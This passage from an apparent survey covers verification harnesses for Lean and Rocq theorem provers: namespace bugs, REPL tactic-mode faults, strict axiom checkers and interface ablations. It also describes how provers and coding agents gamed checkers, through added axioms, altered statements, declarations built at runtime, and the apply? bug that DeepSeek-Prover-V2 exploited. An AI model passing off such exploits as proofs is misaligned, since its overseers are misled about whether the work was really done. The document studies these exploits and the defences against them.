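Yang and colleagues traced lean-gym's errors mainly to the way it handled namespaces. They illustrate this with `read_eq_read'`, a theorem from Lean 3's standard library about buffers, which are list-like structures. It states that two functions for looking up an entry, `read` and `read'`, agree when the position is within the buffer. In the library, the theorem sits inside the namespace `buffer`. Lean-gym only opened that namespace:

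```lean
-- In the library
namespace buffer
theorem read_eq_read' ...

-- In the context that lean-gym built
open buffer
theorem read_eq_read' ...
```

Opening a namespace lets a proof use the namespace's short names but doesn't give them priority. Lean 3 had two functions with the short name `read`: `buffer.read` and `monad_reader.read`. Inside the `buffer` namespace, `read` refers to `buffer.read`, but in lean-gym's context Lean resolved it to `monad_reader.read`. The human proof contains the tactic `unfold read`, which replaces `read` with its definition, and it failed because Lean tried to unfold the wrong function.

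Errors of this kind are concentrated in theorems about functions whose short names also occur elsewhere, so a prover trained through lean-gym would have earned fewer rewards on those theorems. The error message, that Lean had no suitable equations for `read`, was also misleading, because it was true of the function Lean had found but not of the one in the theorem. A prover could probably have avoided the problem by writing `buffer.read` in full, and training would then have rewarded that habit, but a model trained on human proofs mostly writes short names.

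Yang and colleagues' test shows that a harness can reject a fifth of correct proofs without anyone noticing from the training curve alone. It doesn't establish their claim that lean-gym's results are too noisy to serve as feedback for reinforcement learning, because they didn't compare provers trained through each tool, and researchers had already used lean-gym for expert iteration.

The rates apply to Lean 3 and to human proofs, so they are weak evidence about a current harness, but a builder can repeat the test by replaying a library's proofs through the new harness. Every rejection points to a fault in the harness or a limit that is too tight, such as a short timeout that discards slow but correct proofs. Sorting the rejections by file and by tactic would show whether they cluster. Whole-proof harnesses need the test too, because a builder who copies a theorem out of its file and writes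 `open buffer` above it reproduces lean-gym's fault.

### Tactic-mode proofs that never reached the kernel

On 9 April 2025, Matěj Kripner, one of NanoProof's developers, reported that the Lean REPL sometimes accepted proofs of false statements, including 1 = 0. Morrison (2025), in *request for help on the REPL*, confirmed that this happened because the REPL never sent tactic-mode proofs to the kernel. In command mode, the kernel checked the same proofs and Lean reported the errors.

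A client in tactic mode treated an empty list of goals as success, but the list could be empty even when the proof was wrong. Sometimes a tactic left a metavariable unfilled without listing it as a goal, so the proof term still had a hole. In other cases, the proof cited the theorem it was meant to prove. When tactic mode started, Lean had already added the theorem to its environment, with `sorry` in place of a proof. If the REPL ran tactics in that environment, they could use the theorem as though it were already proved.

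The REPL couldn't call the kernel after every tactic, because the kernel rejects any term that still contains metavariables. Morrison proposed calling it once no goals remained, which LeanDojo already did. On 10 April, Morrison merged a fix written by Poiroux. Within hours, Poiroux found that the fix rejected a large class of valid proofs. He prepared a correction that evening and said he believed that, with it, tactic mode no longer accepted any invalid proofs. Morrison merged the correction the next day. Poiroux also added the new check to his own fork of the REPL, for Lean versions as old as 4.7.0-rc1. The known fault is fixed, but a harness running a version of the official REPL from before 11 April 2025 still has it.

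The repair caused new false rejections, because the REPL could not recognize a branched proof as complete. Kripner wrote on 18 April that this happened practically every time a proof branched, and LeanTree's narrower check came out of the same discussion. On 21 April, Poiroux posted a draft that borrowed a method from Pantograph and kept all the goals in one proof state.

The REPL's users disagreed about which error was worse. Poiroux preferred false rejections, arguing that a verifier should never approve a wrong proof. A user called RexWang argued that command mode could catch wrong proofs at the end, whereas a false rejection might stop a search from exploring a correct path. The answer depends on the rest of the harness. If the tactic-mode verdict is the reward, a false acceptance rewards a wrong proof during training, so Poiroux's preference is safer. If the harness checks every finished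 proof again in command mode, RexWang is right, because the second check can catch a false acceptance but can't recover a correct branch that the search has abandoned.

### Why a successful compile is not enough

When a harness sends a complete file through command mode, the kernel checks the proofs. But the kernel confirms only that each proof term matches the statement in the file, given the file's axioms. Xin and colleagues point out that such a file can compile without proving the harness's target statement.

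Besides leaving gaps with `sorry`, a file can declare a new axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. If the axiom is false, every theorem follows from it. A file can also keep the theorem's name but change its statement to something trivial. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a paper on a prover trained by reinforcement learning, lists added axioms and altered statements in a table of cheating patterns. The table also includes files that make Lean stop reading before the theorem, so Lean never checks it and reports no error.

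A file can change what a theorem statement means without changing its text. If the file defines its own `sqrt` and gives it priority over Mathlib's, a claim about `sqrt 4` reads the same but refers to a different function. Comparing the text of the two statements would miss the change, so the harness has to compare the terms that Lean built from them.

Searching the file for forbidden words also misses some cases. Xin and colleagues report that two coding agents, Codex and OpenCode, submitted solutions to the FormalQualBench benchmark that passed an ordinary build but relied on workarounds. In one solution, the word `axiom` never appeared in the source because the file assembled the declaration while Lean was running, so a word filter like the one Milikic and colleagues used would not have caught it.

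*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a less obvious weakness, the tactic `native_decide`. It proves a statement by running compiled code and accepting the result, and it records this as an extra axiom. The proof then depends on Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel, and known bugs in compiled code have led to proofs of false statements. A prover may use the tactic without exploiting a bug, so a builder has to decide in advance whether the harness should accept proofs that use it.

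### Provers that exploited a gap

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 prover trained by reinforcement learning, is the best-documented case in Lean. Before version 4.20.0, Lean had a bug that let some incomplete proofs containing the `apply?` tactic compile as if complete. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench.

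*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter version of the prover benefited from the bug. For every proof that compiled, the experimenters added the command `#print axioms`, ran Lean again, and discarded the proof if it depended on `sorryAx`. The table shows how many apparently successful PutnamBench proofs they removed.

| Attempt budget | Whole-proof sampling | Tree search |
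|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

Tree search produced more than twice as many false proofs as sampling on the same budget. This is probably because a search guided by Lean's responses moves towards whatever Lean accepts, so a wrong verdict has a larger effect even when the model doesn't change. Auditing the proofs after the search corrects the score but doesn't recover the attempts used on the exploit. If the search stops at the first accepted proof and that proof is false, it also loses the chance to find a real one.

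The same audit found no such proofs from two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B. This counts against the claim in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. A prover can learn an exploit only if it first produces one by chance and its own training harness rewards it. The false proofs were concentrated in one model, which fits the idea that the model learned the pattern during training. But the audit examined finished models, so it can't show when the pattern appeared or how training affected it.

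Measurements made during training provide better evidence, though they concern errors by a learned evaluator rather than by Lean. Milikic and colleagues used this evaluator for some of their rewards, and it accepted a growing share of the prover's invalid attempts as training went on. The evaluator stayed fixed, so the change came from the prover.

Tan found a related problem in Dafny, where the checker worked properly but the specifications were weak. In the first training experiments, the verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan later found that the model had earned part of this reward by writing programs that satisfied the formal specification without doing the intended task. The effect on the prover was the same as that of a false acceptance. Tan removed underspecified and vulnerable tasks before the later experiments, which used several rounds of feedback.

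A harness that compares a proof with a given formal statement can't detect a fault in the statement itself. *ProofGate*, a paper on auditing published Lean proofs, therefore considers separately whether a proof is sound, whether the formal statement matches the original problem, and whether the problem is vacuous. A theorem is vacuous if, for example, its hypotheses contradict each other, since anything then follows from them. The paper's audit inspects axioms, looks for banned tactics, searches for counterexamples to the statement, and scores how well the statement matches the problem. A builder could run the last two checks once on each theorem before training, which would take far less compute than running them on every attempt.

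### Rebuilding the file and checking it strictly

Aristotle's search runs in tactic mode, but Harmonic makes the final judgment on a proof by running the complete proof file. According to *Aristotle*, this run reveals any kernel errors and shows which axioms the proof uses and which lemmas in the file it needs. Harmonic's version of the REPL can also check the types of the terms that tactics produce during the search, so the search can drop a faulty branch before it makes more attempts at a proof that the kernel would reject.

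An axiom audit has to allow some axioms, because much of ordinary mathematics in Lean depends on them. AXLE's strict checker, `verify_proof`, permits three from Lean's standard library: `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. `Classical.choice` supplies an element of any type known to have one. `verify_proof` rejects a proof that depends on any other axiom, such as `sorryAx` or the one behind `native_decide`.

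A proof of an altered statement may need no unusual axioms, so `verify_proof` also takes a separate file with the intended theorem and compares the two. Other tools also recheck the compiled declarations with the kernel. Xin and colleagues timed three strict checkers on 1,000 requests from AXLE's traffic, with four requests running at a time on a machine with 16 virtual cores.

| Tool | What it checks | Median time | Requests per second |
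|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_proof` | Gaps, axioms, unsafe code, and whether the theorem matches the given statement | 0.97 s | 0.43 |
| SafeVerify | Everything in the compiled statement file against the submission; reruns the kernel | 10.1 s | 0.107 |
| Comparator | The named theorem against the given statement, and its axioms; reruns the kernel | 95.7 s | 0.026 |
| lean4checker | Reruns the kernel on a compiled file; no comparison with a given statement | not timed | not timed |

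Xin and colleagues did not time lean4checker because it can't check whether a file proves the intended theorem. Lean has included the tool as `leanchecker` since version 4.28.0. SafeVerify and Comparator are slow partly because they reload the imports for every request. Comparator returned no verdict within ten minutes on 62 of the 1,000 requests.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends using the strictest possible verification to compute the reward. At the rates in the table, checking a training batch of 4,096 attempts on that machine would take more than ten hours with SafeVerify and nearly two days with Comparator. But only attempts that compile can be falsely accepted, so the harness can compile everything first and run the strict checker only on the attempts that pass. If a tenth of the attempts compile, SafeVerify would need about an hour. That is still long for one training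 step, but the work is easy to split among machines.

### Where the strict checkers disagree

`verify_proof` and Comparator agreed on all 938 requests for which Comparator reached a verdict. This is limited evidence that `verify_proof` doesn't accept bad proofs, because both tools rejected 880 of these requests and accepted only 58. Xin and colleagues also built one of the tools they compared.

SafeVerify disagreed with `verify_proof` on seven requests, rejecting proofs that both other tools accepted. The seven files contained private helpers, which are definitions or lemmas hidden from other files. Lean stores a private helper under a name that includes its module's name. The intended theorem and the submission were in separate modules, so the same helper had a different name in each. SafeVerify looked in the submission for every declaration from the intended theorem's file and reported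 the helpers as missing, although the main theorem matched.

These were false rejections. They make up less than 1% of all requests but 12% of the 58 proofs that `verify_proof` accepted, and they all have the same cause. If a harness used SafeVerify for its rewards, the prover might never earn a reward for a theorem whose statement file contained such a helper, however many correct proofs it wrote.

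`verify_proof` can also wrongly accept a proof. It assumes that every declaration in the Lean environment passed a kernel check when it was added, but Lean code can add a declaration without that check. `verify_proof` would then accept a false theorem that lean4checker would reject. Xin and colleagues chose this trade-off for speed. They have seen no ordinary request that exploits it, and they advise anyone who checks hostile or outside code to add a stricter tool.

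Whether a prover in training counts as hostile is debatable. It doesn't set out to deceive the harness, and it is unlikely to write the code for an exploit by chance. But the traffic shows only what provers write now, and if a prover did write an exploit once, training would make it more likely to do so again. Running a kernel recheck on the accepted proofs, or on a random sample of them, would reveal an exploit before it had been rewarded many times.

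Some faults are in Lean itself. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 let a bogus proof of the theorem appear checked. Lean's developers fixed it in 4.34.0-rc1. Training projects may be slow to adopt such fixes, because a prover learns the library names and error messages of one version and may do worse on the next. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* was still finding proofs that relied on the `apply?` bug in August 2026, long after Lean 4.20.0 had removed it.

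## Experiments that change only the interface

The claim that a harness shapes which proofs a prover finds rests on three premises:

1. Harnesses differ in what they let a prover express, see and complete.
2. Training rewards a prover only for what passes its harness.
3. A stronger model or a larger number of attempts does not cancel these differences.

Yang and colleagues found direct evidence that harnesses differ, as many correct proofs failed in lean-gym but passed in LeanDojo. Some interfaces also handle tactics such as `conv` poorly. The premise about rewards is true almost by definition when the reward depends only on whether the proof assistant accepts the proof. Even Kim and Yun, who also score individual tactics, give positive scores only to tactics in proofs that pass.

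The simplest way to test an interface's effect is to keep the model fixed, change the interface, and count how many theorems the model proves. It is much less certain that differences found this way persist with stronger models and more attempts.

### A Rocq interface built one feature at a time

Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge (2026), in *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface*, ran this test with the proof assistant Rocq. They started with a server whose only tool compiled a whole file. Claude Fable 5, a large model, then proposed and programmed one new feature at a time. Smaller models tried a fixed set of problems with each new version, and the feature stayed if they did better. The researchers chose Rocq partly because current models are less likely to have seen solutions to the standard benchmarks in Rocq than in Lean.

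In most of the tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted each of 60 problems twice. Each attempt was limited to 300 seconds and 30 calls to the server. The table shows how many attempts each feature changed from failure to success, and how many it changed from success to failure.

| Feature | Gained | Lost | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a proof step by step, go back, show the goals | 12 | 5 | Yes |
| Try up to eight tactics in one call and keep the first that works | 13 | 2 | Yes |
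| Print goals in a shorter form | 2 | 5 | No |
| Search the library for lemmas | 4 | 6 | No |
| Correct Lean-like syntax in error messages | 7 | 5 | Yes |
| Run a list of automatic tactics (`auto_close`) | 10 | 3 | Yes |
| Suggest similar names when a lemma name is unknown | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| Add facts about squares to help `auto_close` | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Check a whole proof, with Haiku | 4 | 8 | Yes |
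| Check a whole proof, with Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 2 | Yes |

Stepping, trying several tactics and automatic closing all helped. Lemma search did not help, although the agents used it heavily. The whole-proof check helped Sonnet but slightly hurt Haiku, so the best interface can depend on the model. Part of Sonnet's gain made up for an earlier drop in its results, which Claude Fable 5 had added the check to fix.

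The rule for keeping a feature was loose. It divided the problems into easy, medium and hard, and generally accepted a feature that gained at least two attempts in one group without losing more than two in another. Suppose a useless feature changes four outcomes in each group at random. The chance that no group loses more than two is (15/16)³, and the chance that, in addition, no group gains two is (10/16)³. The feature therefore passes with probability:

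$$\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^3-\left(\tfrac{10}{16}\right)^3\approx 0.58$$

The features in the table each changed between 7 and 18 outcomes, so twelve is realistic. The results for single features are therefore weak evidence. Lemma search, for instance, would have passed with one more success on a hard problem. The combined effect is much clearer. When Viennot and colleagues gave the first and last versions of the server four attempts at each of the 60 problems, the last version did better on 22 and worse on none.

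### Results on new problems

The main test compared the compiler-only server and the evolved server with Rocq-MCP, an established server that also lets an agent work through a proof interactively. It used the 244 test problems of miniF2F-Rocq, a translation of miniF2F, none of which had been used in the design. Each model made two attempts per problem, each limited to 300 seconds and 200 calls. The last column shows how much the evolved server reduced failures compared with Rocq-MCP.

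| Model | Compiler only | Rocq-MCP | Evolved server | Fewer failures than with Rocq-MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .17 | .33 | .48 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | .50 | .72 | .80 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | .43 | .72 | .76 | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | .54 | .80 | .88 | 40% |

These effects are large for a change that doesn't alter the model. Haiku with the evolved server scored nearly as high as Sonnet with the compiler-only server, and higher than Opus with the compiler-only server.

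Much of the benefit came from the agents writing less. With only a compiler, an agent has to send the whole file again after every change, while an interactive session keeps the finished part of the proof. On problems they solved with all three servers, the agents wrote about 6,600 tokens per problem with the compiler-only server and 1,600 with the evolved one, averaged over the four models. Opus took 93 seconds on these problems with the compiler and 33 seconds with the evolved server. Some slower attempts fail because of the 300-second limit, so the gap in success rates might be smaller if the agents had more time.

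Viennot and colleagues also gave three of the models five larger projects, in which an agent had to write several files of definitions and proofs. Of the 50 runs with each server, 21 succeeded with the compiler-only server, 25 with Rocq-MCP and 30 with the evolved server. The order is the same, but with only five projects and a few runs of each, much of the difference could be due to chance.

### Imports and automatic tactics

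Loading some of Rocq's automatic tactics in advance had the largest measured effect of any feature. It is missing from the table above because the researchers tested it on other problems. These tactics, such as `lia` for integer arithmetic, normally need an extra import. The harness rejected any proof that added an import, since an import can hide a changed definition, so it rejected some valid proofs. Once the tactics were already loaded, proofs could use them without the import. On the validation half of miniF2F-Rocq, 99 of 488 attempts changed from failing to passing and 5 changed from passing to failing, a net improvement of 19 percentage points.

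This strongly supports the premise that harnesses differ in what they let a prover complete. It also complicates the comparison with the compiler-only server, which predates the change. Haiku's scores on that server and the evolved one differ by 31 points, and the missing imports could account for more than half of that gap. A compiler-only server with the same tactics loaded would have been a fairer test of what interaction adds.

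Automatic tactics also account directly for part of the gain. When Viennot and colleagues ran `auto_close` on the test problems without any model, it solved 52 of the 244 (21%), more than Haiku solved with the compiler alone. Most of the 52 were easy problems, and people wrote the tactics that solved them. An interface can therefore raise a prover's score by supplying proofs that the prover did not have to find. But automation can't explain the whole result, because with the evolved server, Haiku solved 48% and Terra 88%.

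### Whether stronger models need a better interface

Among the Claude models, the evolved server's lead over Rocq-MCP shrank from 15 points with Haiku to 8 with Sonnet and 4 with Opus. This is evidence against the premise that the lead stays the same with a stronger model. If the trend continued, the choice between two good interactive servers would soon stop affecting the success rate.

But the trend is based on three models, and Opus, supposedly the strongest, scored no higher than Sonnet with any of the three servers. GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest scores of all, and its lead was 8 points. A lead in percentage points also tends to shrink as scores approach 100%. The evolved server removed a larger share of the remaining failures with Terra than with any other model.

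The gap between the compiler-only server and the evolved server was 31 points with Haiku, 30 with Sonnet, 33 with Opus and 34 with Terra. Under these limits, better models did not make up for the weakest interface, though the problem with imports may have affected all four.

### The same tools in Lean

The clearest counter-evidence comes from the same study. Viennot and colleagues rebuilt the evolved server for Lean with the same tools and compared it with a compiler-only server and lean-lsp-mcp, which gives agents access to Lean's editor functions. Sonnet made two attempts at each of 60 PutnamBench problems. The table gives the number of successful attempts, calculated from the published rates.

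| Server | Easy (of 40) | Medium (of 40) | Hard (of 40) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler only | 37 | 2 | 0 | .33 |
| Port of the evolved server | 33 | 7 | 0 | .33 |
| lean-lsp-mcp | 38 | 12 | 0 | .42 |

The port did no better than the compiler overall and worse than lean-lsp-mcp. Sonnet's 30-point advantage in Rocq did not recur. The port was faster, however, taking 64 seconds on the problems that all three servers solved, compared with 82 for the compiler and 86 for lean-lsp-mcp.

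Viennot and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that Sonnet may have seen solutions to these problems during training, since many are on GitHub. This contamination would explain why the compiler did so well on the easy problems, because a model that remembers a proof can write it out in full and needs only a compiler. It doesn't explain why lean-lsp-mcp beat the port, because Sonnet would have remembered the same proofs with both.

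The other possible explanation is that Sonnet was trained to use lean-lsp-mcp. This would account for the difference between the two interactive servers, but there is no direct evidence for it. A simple check would be to rename lean-lsp-mcp's tools and change their formats. If Sonnet's score fell, familiarity with the tools would probably be part of the advantage.

A simpler explanation may be that lean-lsp-mcp suits Lean better. Some of the evolved server's features addressed problems specific to Rocq. For example, hints that turn Lean syntax into Rocq syntax are of no use in Lean. Viennot and colleagues propose evolving a new server for Lean, starting from the compiler, to show which features help in both systems.

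The test was also too small to support firm conclusions. The two interactive servers differed by ten successes out of 120 attempts, and half of that difference came from 20 medium problems. No server solved a hard problem, so the hard third of the test could not distinguish between them.

### Taking tools away from capable agents

Another way to measure an interface is to start with a full set of tools and remove some. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) did this with 72 Lean problems from advanced mathematics. These problems usually require an agent to write definitions and lemmas before it can prove the main theorem. The agents had the Lean REPL, a command to build the whole project, the Loogle search tool for Mathlib, and tools for reading and editing files. They could spend up to $200 on each problem.

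| Tools available | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All, in three runs | 38, 36, 38 | 43, 44, 43 |
| All except the REPL | 36 | 45 |
| All except Loogle | 35 | 44 |
| All except the build command | 24 | 39 |
| All except the REPL and the build command | 1 | 4 |
| File tools only | 1 | 1 |

Removing the REPL or Loogle made almost no difference, but removing both ways of running Lean, the REPL and the build command, left the agents nearly helpless. A strong agent needs some way to get feedback from Lean but can often work around the loss of a particular tool. When the build command was missing, Sol reconstructed it through the REPL on 26 problems. Without Loogle, Sol searched the library's files, and its median number of file reads rose from about 7 to 55.

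These substitutes can be expensive. Removing the REPL raised Gemini's median spending by a factor of about 1.84 on the 34 problems it solved both with all the tools and without the REPL. Sol's spending did not rise comparably.

Two other experiments also found small effects on success and larger ones on cost. *IneqAgent* (2026) describes an agent that proves inequalities with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The basic agent, which revised its proofs using Lean's feedback, solved 168 of 186 problems within two hours each. Adding a tree search over lemmas and a symbolic prover raised this to 175. The average model cost per solved problem fell by 71%, from 4.67 cents to 1.36, although each average covers only the problems that version solved. In *VERITAS*, removing the retriever, the automation or the search tree changed the number of theorems proved by at most two. Hiding Lean's errors and the rejected attempts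 reduced it by four with one model and five with another.

Differences in available time and money may explain much of the gap between these results and those from Rocq. With 300 seconds per attempt, as in the Rocq experiment, a clumsy interface uses up time the agent needs to find the proof, whereas an agent with two hours or $200 can be slow and still succeed. A training run usually has to keep attempts short, so it may resemble the Rocq experiment more closely.

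The effect of an interface change depends heavily on the task. Lemma search, for example, did not help in Rocq, and strong agents could do without Loogle in Lean. But *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that search tools raised the success rate on 100 PutnamBench problems, because the agent spent less time on names and syntax and more on the open goals. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) let agents change their own tools, and most of the new tools caught lemma names that the model had made up rather than giving the agents a new way to plan a proof. A search tool probably helps most when the model can do the mathematics but often makes mistakes about what the library contains.

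A harness's rule for ending attempts can also affect success. In early experiments, Arnal and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes gave up after using very little of their budget, so they added a rule that made these agents continue but gave them no new information about Lean or the theorem. On the full benchmark of 341 problems, Gemini solved 179 with the rule but would have solved only 138 if each attempt had ended when the agent first gave up. Claude Opus 5 solved 211 either way. Without the rule, Gemini would have ranked below Kimi K3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 instead of above them.

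### Whether more attempts make up the difference

Repeated runs helped the agents in AutoformBench only a little. For both Gemini and Sol with all the tools, three runs together solved only one more problem than the best single run. Each run was already a long series of attempts and corrections, so this doesn't show how much sampling could help a prover that writes short proofs without feedback.

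For such provers, more attempts can matter more than the interface. Akbudak, Ulusan and colleagues (2026), in *TREETHINK*, tested the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on miniF2F, where it solved 49.4% of the problems with one whole-proof attempt. Two kinds of tree search, each with 512 expansions and three candidate steps per expansion, raised the score to 54.9% and 57.4%. But Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak (2025), in *RLMEval*, cite a score of 75.6% for the same model with 32 whole-proof attempts. The comparison is rough because the prompts and length limits may have differed, but it suggests that more sampling can make up for a simpler interface.

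Repeated sampling helps less on research-level problems. Poiroux and colleagues gave several trained provers 128 attempts at each of 613 theorems from six Lean projects. Most of the models' scores kept rising with more attempts, but the gains became noticeably smaller. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 8.8% of the theorems when it could use only the projects' main results, and 14.7%, or about 36 more theorems, when the harness also made their supporting lemmas available. However, those lemmas also supply part of the mathematical argument, which makes the problems themselves easier.

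More attempts don't cancel the difference when the harness makes a correct proof impossible to complete, as with the Rocq proofs that needed an import. If the harness only makes the proof slower or less likely, enough attempts may eventually produce it, and the practical question is how many the project can run.

### Moving a trained prover to another harness

The Rocq study and AutoformBench kept the models' weights fixed, so their results show the effect of an interface at test time. A prover trained through one harness may also learn behavior that suits that harness but works less well in another.

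TREETHINK runs DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model for writing complete proofs, in a library that by default stops a model at the end of each line and gives it the proof so far before asking for the next line. The prover scored higher than it did in a single attempt, but the search used far more computation, so the result doesn't show whether the change of format hurt its performance.

Some models are now trained for a particular interface. Mistral AI says it trained *Leanstral*, released in March 2026, to perform best with lean-lsp-mcp. Its successor, Leanstral 1.5, was trained in two harnesses. In one, it submitted a complete proof and revised it after seeing Lean's messages. In the other, it edited files, ran commands and used Lean's language server. Mistral AI highly recommends installing lean-lsp-mcp with the newer model but lists it as optional. Neither announcement compares the model's scores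 with and without the server, so the benefit of matching the model to its tools is unknown.

Training a model with a particular interface makes interfaces harder to compare. If researchers use Leanstral to test lean-lsp-mcp against a new server, lean-lsp-mcp has an advantage because the model was trained with it. A new interface could then look worse simply because no model has been trained with it, and developers would have a reason to keep training on the established one.

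Changing the text around a theorem can also affect a prover's performance. Poiroux and colleagues showed each prover everything before the theorem in its file, which they warn may have disadvantaged provers trained on self-contained theorems. *TaoBench* (2026) raises the related possibility that provers trained mostly on Mathlib struggle when a project defines the same ideas differently.

### Moving to another version of Lean

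Upgrading Lean partly changes the harness, because a new version can change library names, error messages and the behaviour of tactics. The six projects in RLMEval used versions from 4.7.0-rc2 to 4.14.0-rc3. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 got its highest score, 32.1%, on the project with the oldest version, and the top score on one project with a newer version was only 2.73%. But human proofs of the main theorems averaged 8.8 lines in the first project and 27.0 in the second, a difference in difficulty large enough to hide any effect of the version.

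*Lean Refactor* (2026), a paper on rewriting proofs, describes a better design. It uses the same self-contained PutnamBench proofs with Lean 4.14.0, 4.16.0 and 4.22.0, and compares a model that gets no advice with one that gets advice selected for the target version. The training data for one of the two models tested predates all three releases, so any information about them must come from the harness. The paper leaves out research projects because their code often fails to compile on another Lean version, however good the rewritten proof is.

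A harness that returns Lean's messages can also help a model make up for some missing knowledge of a Lean version by itself. Mistral AI asked Leanstral about a script that had stopped working in Lean 4.29.0-rc6, a version too new to have been in its training. The model wrote test code, reproduced the failure, and found that the tactic `rw` could no longer unfold a name introduced with `def`. It proposed using `abbrev` instead, which lets `rw` unfold the name. This is a single example, chosen by the model's developer.

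Moving to a new version of Lean can also expose proofs that were never valid, such as those DeepSeek-Prover-V2 produced by exploiting the `apply?` bug. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, the tactic closed a goal with a hidden `sorry`, and another error then stopped Lean before it added the theorem or printed the usual warning. On a version without the bug, the same prover would lose credit for any proof that relied on it, even though its ability to prove theorems had not changed.

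### Training one model through two harnesses

The experiments with frozen models don't show how much a harness changes what a prover learns. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) compares DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 before and after reinforcement learning, and concludes that training left it exploring too few kinds of proof. This is consistent with rewards shaping the prover, but a prover could narrow its range under any harness, so the comparison doesn't show that the harness caused the narrowing.

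To separate the effects, researchers would have to train the same starting model through two harnesses, A and B, and test both of the resulting provers in each. Let *s*(*i*, *j*) be the score of a prover trained through harness *i* and tested through harness *j*. The advantage of testing a prover in the harness that trained it is then:

$$\frac{s(A,A)+s(B,B)-s(A,B)-s(B,A)}{2}$$

Suppose the prover trained through A scores 60% in A and 50% in B, while the prover trained through B scores 52% in A and 56% in B. The formula gives 7 points. A team that tested both provers only in A would find the one trained through A ahead by 8 points and might conclude that A was the better training harness, although the prover trained through B leads by 6 points in B.

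No published study seems to have done this with two complete harnesses. The Rocq study changes *j* but keeps the model fixed, so it covers only half of the experiment. The closest work on the other half is the comparison of training time limits by Milikic and colleagues and the comparison of rewards by Kim and Yun. Each changed only one part of the harness, so neither can show what happens when the available tactics, the observations and the acceptance test all change together.

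A university group could run the full experiment. Milikic and colleagues needed about 400 GPU-hours per training run with Lean alone. At that rate, two harnesses with two random seeds each would take about 1,600 GPU-hours, plus the compute for testing. Repeated seeds are necessary because many of the reported differences between training methods are small enough to be due to chance.
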